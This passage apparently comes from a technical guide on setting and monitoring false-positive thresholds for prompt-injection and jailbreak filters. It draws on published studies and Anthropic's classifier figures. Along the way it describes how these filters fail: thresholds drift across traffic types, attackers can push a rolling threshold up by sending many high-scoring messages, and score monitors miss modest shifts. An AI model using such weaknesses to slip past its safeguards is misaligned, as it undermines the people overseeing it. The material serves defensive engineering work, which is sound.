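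Unlabelled traffic will contain a few attacks. If ten of the 10,000 messages are attacks and all ten score near the top, a threshold set for a 1% budget flags 90 harmless messages, or 0.9%, which hardly matters. With a budget of 0.1%, however, all ten flagged messages could be attacks, and the threshold would be higher than necessary. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring messages and remove the attacks before taking the quantile. The remaining messages barely affect the result, so they hardly need labelling.

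### How many messages the sample needs

If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless messages is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Zero false alarms in 3,000 harmless messages therefore only supports an FPR below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A service that receives a million harmless messages a day could still have nearly 1,000 false alarms daily.

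Each false alarm in the sample increases the number of inputs needed to support the same claim:

| False alarms seen | Harmless inputs needed to support an FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

A quantile threshold also has sampling error. With 1,000 harmless messages and a 1% FPR budget, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true FPR has a 90% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.6%. With 10,000 messages, that range narrows to 0.84% to 1.17%.

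These figures assume independent messages. One person's messages tend to resemble each other, so 3,000 messages from 50 people are weaker evidence than one message from each of 3,000 people. The figures also account only for random sampling error. The error can be much larger if the sample contains a different kind of text from the traffic being filtered.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured that larger error. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection written by Databricks employees, and applied them unchanged to 500 harmless prompts from each of ToxicChat and WildChat. Four of their detectors (MTK, a linear probe, GradSafe and HiddenDetect) use an LLM's internal signals. A fifth, windowed perplexity, computes perplexity for parts of the text. The table gives the lowest and highest FPR for each detector across four LLMs.

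| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat | FPR on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | Above 5% on all four LLMs |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 15.2% to 25.6% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 9.6% to 28.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 1.6% to 12.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 15.6% to 16.6% |

On each collection, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and LLM exceeded the 5% FPR budget. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, its FPR stayed lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

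The thresholds were too low because Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. Dolly also supplied some of the harmless examples that MTK and the linear probe use as a reference, which may have widened the gap. Perplexity uses no such examples, but it also overshot.

Thresholds moved between ToxicChat and WildChat stayed closer to the FPR budget, though they didn't match it exactly. The paper doesn't report the FPRs for those transfers, but it does for thresholds set on real users' prompts and tested on separate ones. With a 5% budget, MTK's FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4%. With a 1% budget, all five detectors had FPRs between 0.4% and 2.0%, or two to ten of the 500 test prompts.

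Correcting the threshold reduced recall. Average recall over twelve attack families fell from 95.4% with the Dolly threshold to 70.5% with the ToxicChat one for the linear probe on Llama-2, and from 75.4% to 35.0% for GradSafe on Mistral. Much of the recall at the Dolly threshold had therefore depended on allowing far more false alarms than the budget permitted. With a 1% false-alarm budget, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% recall.

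A small change in the threshold can also greatly change recall for one kind of attack. On Llama-2, MTK's recall for one attack family rose from 11.4% to 100% as its FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An average over all attacks would largely hide this jump.

Four of the five detectors use model internals, so the results apply to text classifiers only by analogy. Perplexity is the closest to an input filter because it scores only the text.

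### The same test on text classifiers

*Confidently Wrong* has more direct evidence. Biswas's 1% thresholds for three text classifiers came from only 399 harmless prompts, so about four scores determined each one. On other harmless texts, the FPR was higher in every case:

| Harmless texts | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts from a jailbreak data set | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
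| Emails and tables from BIPIA | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

Protect AI's threshold held on the ordinary prompts but failed badly on documents. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model did much better on documents than on prompts. An engineer couldn't have predicted this from the original 1%. The texts are curated, and NotInject is deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate the FPR on live traffic.

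Some classifiers may have no single threshold that suits every application. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the threshold of Meta's original Prompt Guard on four sets of short texts and found no value that gave both a low FPR and few missed attacks on all four. In their main comparison, Prompt Guard's FPR was 10% on passages from Dolly, 18% on BoolQ's reading passages, 53% on multiple-choice answers and 93% on texts from everyday language tasks such as spam detection. The researchers had removed the model's separate "jailbreak" class, so the released version might behave differently.

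Prompt Guard was the only text classifier whose threshold the researchers varied. Two detectors that read model internals, AttentionTracker and TaskTracker, had the same problem. The researchers' own detector, PIShield, also reads internals but kept both error rates low over a wide range of thresholds. It was trained on attacks that were ordinary instructions inserted into harmless text, similar to many of the test attacks, so it may be more sensitive to the threshold on other attacks.

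Another reason for caution about the comparison is that Zou and colleagues report a false positive rate of 33% for InjecGuard on long stories and 0% for PIGuard, while *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that the two models gave identical scores. The two groups may have used different versions or split long texts differently.

Thresholds sometimes carry over to real traffic. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a prompt-injection contest built around emails. The researchers set several defences to a 5% false-positive rate (FPR) on small samples that included synthetic emails, then tested them on 1,000 real Enron emails. An LLM judge flagged 5.0%, and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. The text classifier flagged none, which suggests its FPR is below about 0.3%. That is well within the 5% target, but a lower threshold might have caught more attacks.

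### What operators have published

The most detailed production figures come from Anthropic, whose Constitutional Classifiers screen for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, and an improved version about 1.74%. A version limited to chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. With so few, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

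Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report lower refusal rates in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, a pair of input and output classifiers then refused 0.073%, and a single classifier that reads the question and answer together refused 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, so the thresholds set on WildChat were somewhat higher than necessary.

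Anthropic's final system in that study flagged 0.05% of production traffic over a month. Its initial check, which uses little compute, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 extra checks and 500 refusals. Some of the 500 may be real attacks, so there could be fewer false alarms.

These rates are a poor guide to prompt injection, because many harmless emails and web pages contain instructions, whereas few harmless conversations resemble a request for a chemical weapon. No operator of a hybrid prompt-injection filter seems to have published its false-positive rate on live traffic, and operators of related systems disclose little. For example, *SIRF* (2026) describes a content-risk system that has run in production for months, with cutoffs set at percentiles of its scores. The operator withholds the exact thresholds, traffic volumes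 and confidence intervals, citing compliance.

### When to refit

A threshold is valid for one exact filter and one kind of traffic. A new version of the classifier needs a new threshold even if it is as accurate as the old one, as Shire and Kim's retrained models showed. A change to the normaliser also calls for refitting the threshold, because the classifier may then score different text.

Adding a rule before the classifier can push the filter over its false-positive budget, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the budget is 1% and the classifier flags 100 of 10,000 harmless messages. A new rule blocks 60 harmless messages, including 40 that the classifier already flagged, so the filter now stops 120, or 1.2%. To return to 1%, the engineer must raise the classifier's threshold until it flags only 40 of the harmless messages that the rule lets through, instead of 60.

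New kinds of users can have a larger effect on the false positive rate (FPR). In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the FPR was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% on graduate-level ones from GPQA. An operator that signs up a university chemistry department should expect its old threshold to flag too many harmless questions.

Before releasing a new filter, the engineer can refit the threshold by running a recent sample of harmless messages, stored in their original form, through the complete filter and taking the quantile again. The engineer should then test the filter on known attacks, because a higher threshold may miss more of them.

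Attacks also change, and a detector can miss more of them while its FPR stays stable. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on later months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts cut these misses from 4% to 0.3% at an FPR of 0.1%, about as well as weekly retraining on human labels. The method relies on attacks changing slowly, because if the detector labels a wholly new attack as harmless, it then trains on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, which may be less true of a filter that people are trying to defeat.

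### Fixed and rolling thresholds

A threshold can be fixed until someone changes it, or it can be recalculated from recent traffic, for example as the hundredth-highest score among the latest 10,000 messages. This rolling threshold adjusts to new users automatically, but it flags about 1% of traffic regardless of how many attacks there are.

If 300 of 10,000 messages are attacks and all of them score above every harmless message, a rolling threshold would flag only about 100 of them. A fixed threshold would catch every attack that scored above it. Attackers who send enough high-scoring messages can therefore raise a rolling threshold for everyone, even unintentionally.

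Leaving flagged messages out of the window doesn't solve this, because the highest 1% of scores, including those of harmless messages, would disappear each time the operator recalculated the threshold. The threshold would keep falling and the filter would flag more and more messages. Flagged messages that a reviewer finds harmless have to go back into the window. The operator can also limit how many messages each account contributes.

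A safer arrangement is to enforce a fixed threshold and calculate the rolling one only for comparison. If the two start to differ, a person can find out whether the users, the software or the attacks have changed before approving a new value. The log then shows which threshold applied to each message. This information was missing when CASCADE changed its thresholds after a warm-up period.

### Monitoring a filter in use

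Labels for live traffic arrive late, if at all, so monitoring usually starts with the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a window of recent scores with a fixed sample of earlier ones. This statistic is the largest difference, across all possible scores, between the shares of the two samples at or below a given score.

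The monitor detected 86.8% of artificial changes without a false alarm on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 messages, it took about 40 messages on average to detect a change. The changes were drastic, however, since most replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. On mixed traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. Detection speed also depended on the classifier, so he recommends tuning the monitor for each one.

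Such a monitor can miss changes that matter to users. If the FPR rises from 1% to 3%, the monitor must detect a difference of about 0.02 in the statistic, but two samples of 100 messages from identical traffic typically differ by about 0.12. Counting flags is more sensitive because, at a 1% FPR, 1,000 harmless messages produce about ten flags, and 30 would be very unlikely by chance.

The operator should count flags separately for each language and application. Suppose 95% of harmless messages are in English, with an FPR of 0.5%, and 5% are in Thai, with an FPR of 10%. The overall rate is 0.975%, which is within a 1% budget even though the filter blocks one in ten harmless Thai messages. Small groups need to be observed for longer, because zero false alarms in 300 messages only supports an FPR below about 1%.

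Missing scores need a separate count. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per answer, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. A program that replaces an empty answer with a default score can therefore look perfectly stable even when its LLM judge returns no valid scores.

Flag counts don't measure missed attacks, so people also need to label samples of allowed traffic. Suppose the filter allows a million messages, of which 20,000 scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find ten attacks, which suggests about 200 in that group. They also read 1,000 of the other 980,000 and find none. By the 3/n rule, that group could still contain up to about 2,900 attacks. If reviewers sampled only the messages just below the threshold, they could overlook most of the missed attacks.

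Before enforcing a new filter or threshold, an operator can run it on live traffic and only record what it would have blocked. Anthropic measured its 0.05% flag rate in a trial of this kind, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Reviewers can label the messages the new filter would have blocked, and engineers can compare the old and new filters on the same traffic. The old filter should stay in force during the trial.

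Trials have to be long when flags are rare. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 200,000 messages produce about 100 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Even a long trial can't show how attackers will respond to the new filter, because the filter doesn't yet block any of their messages.
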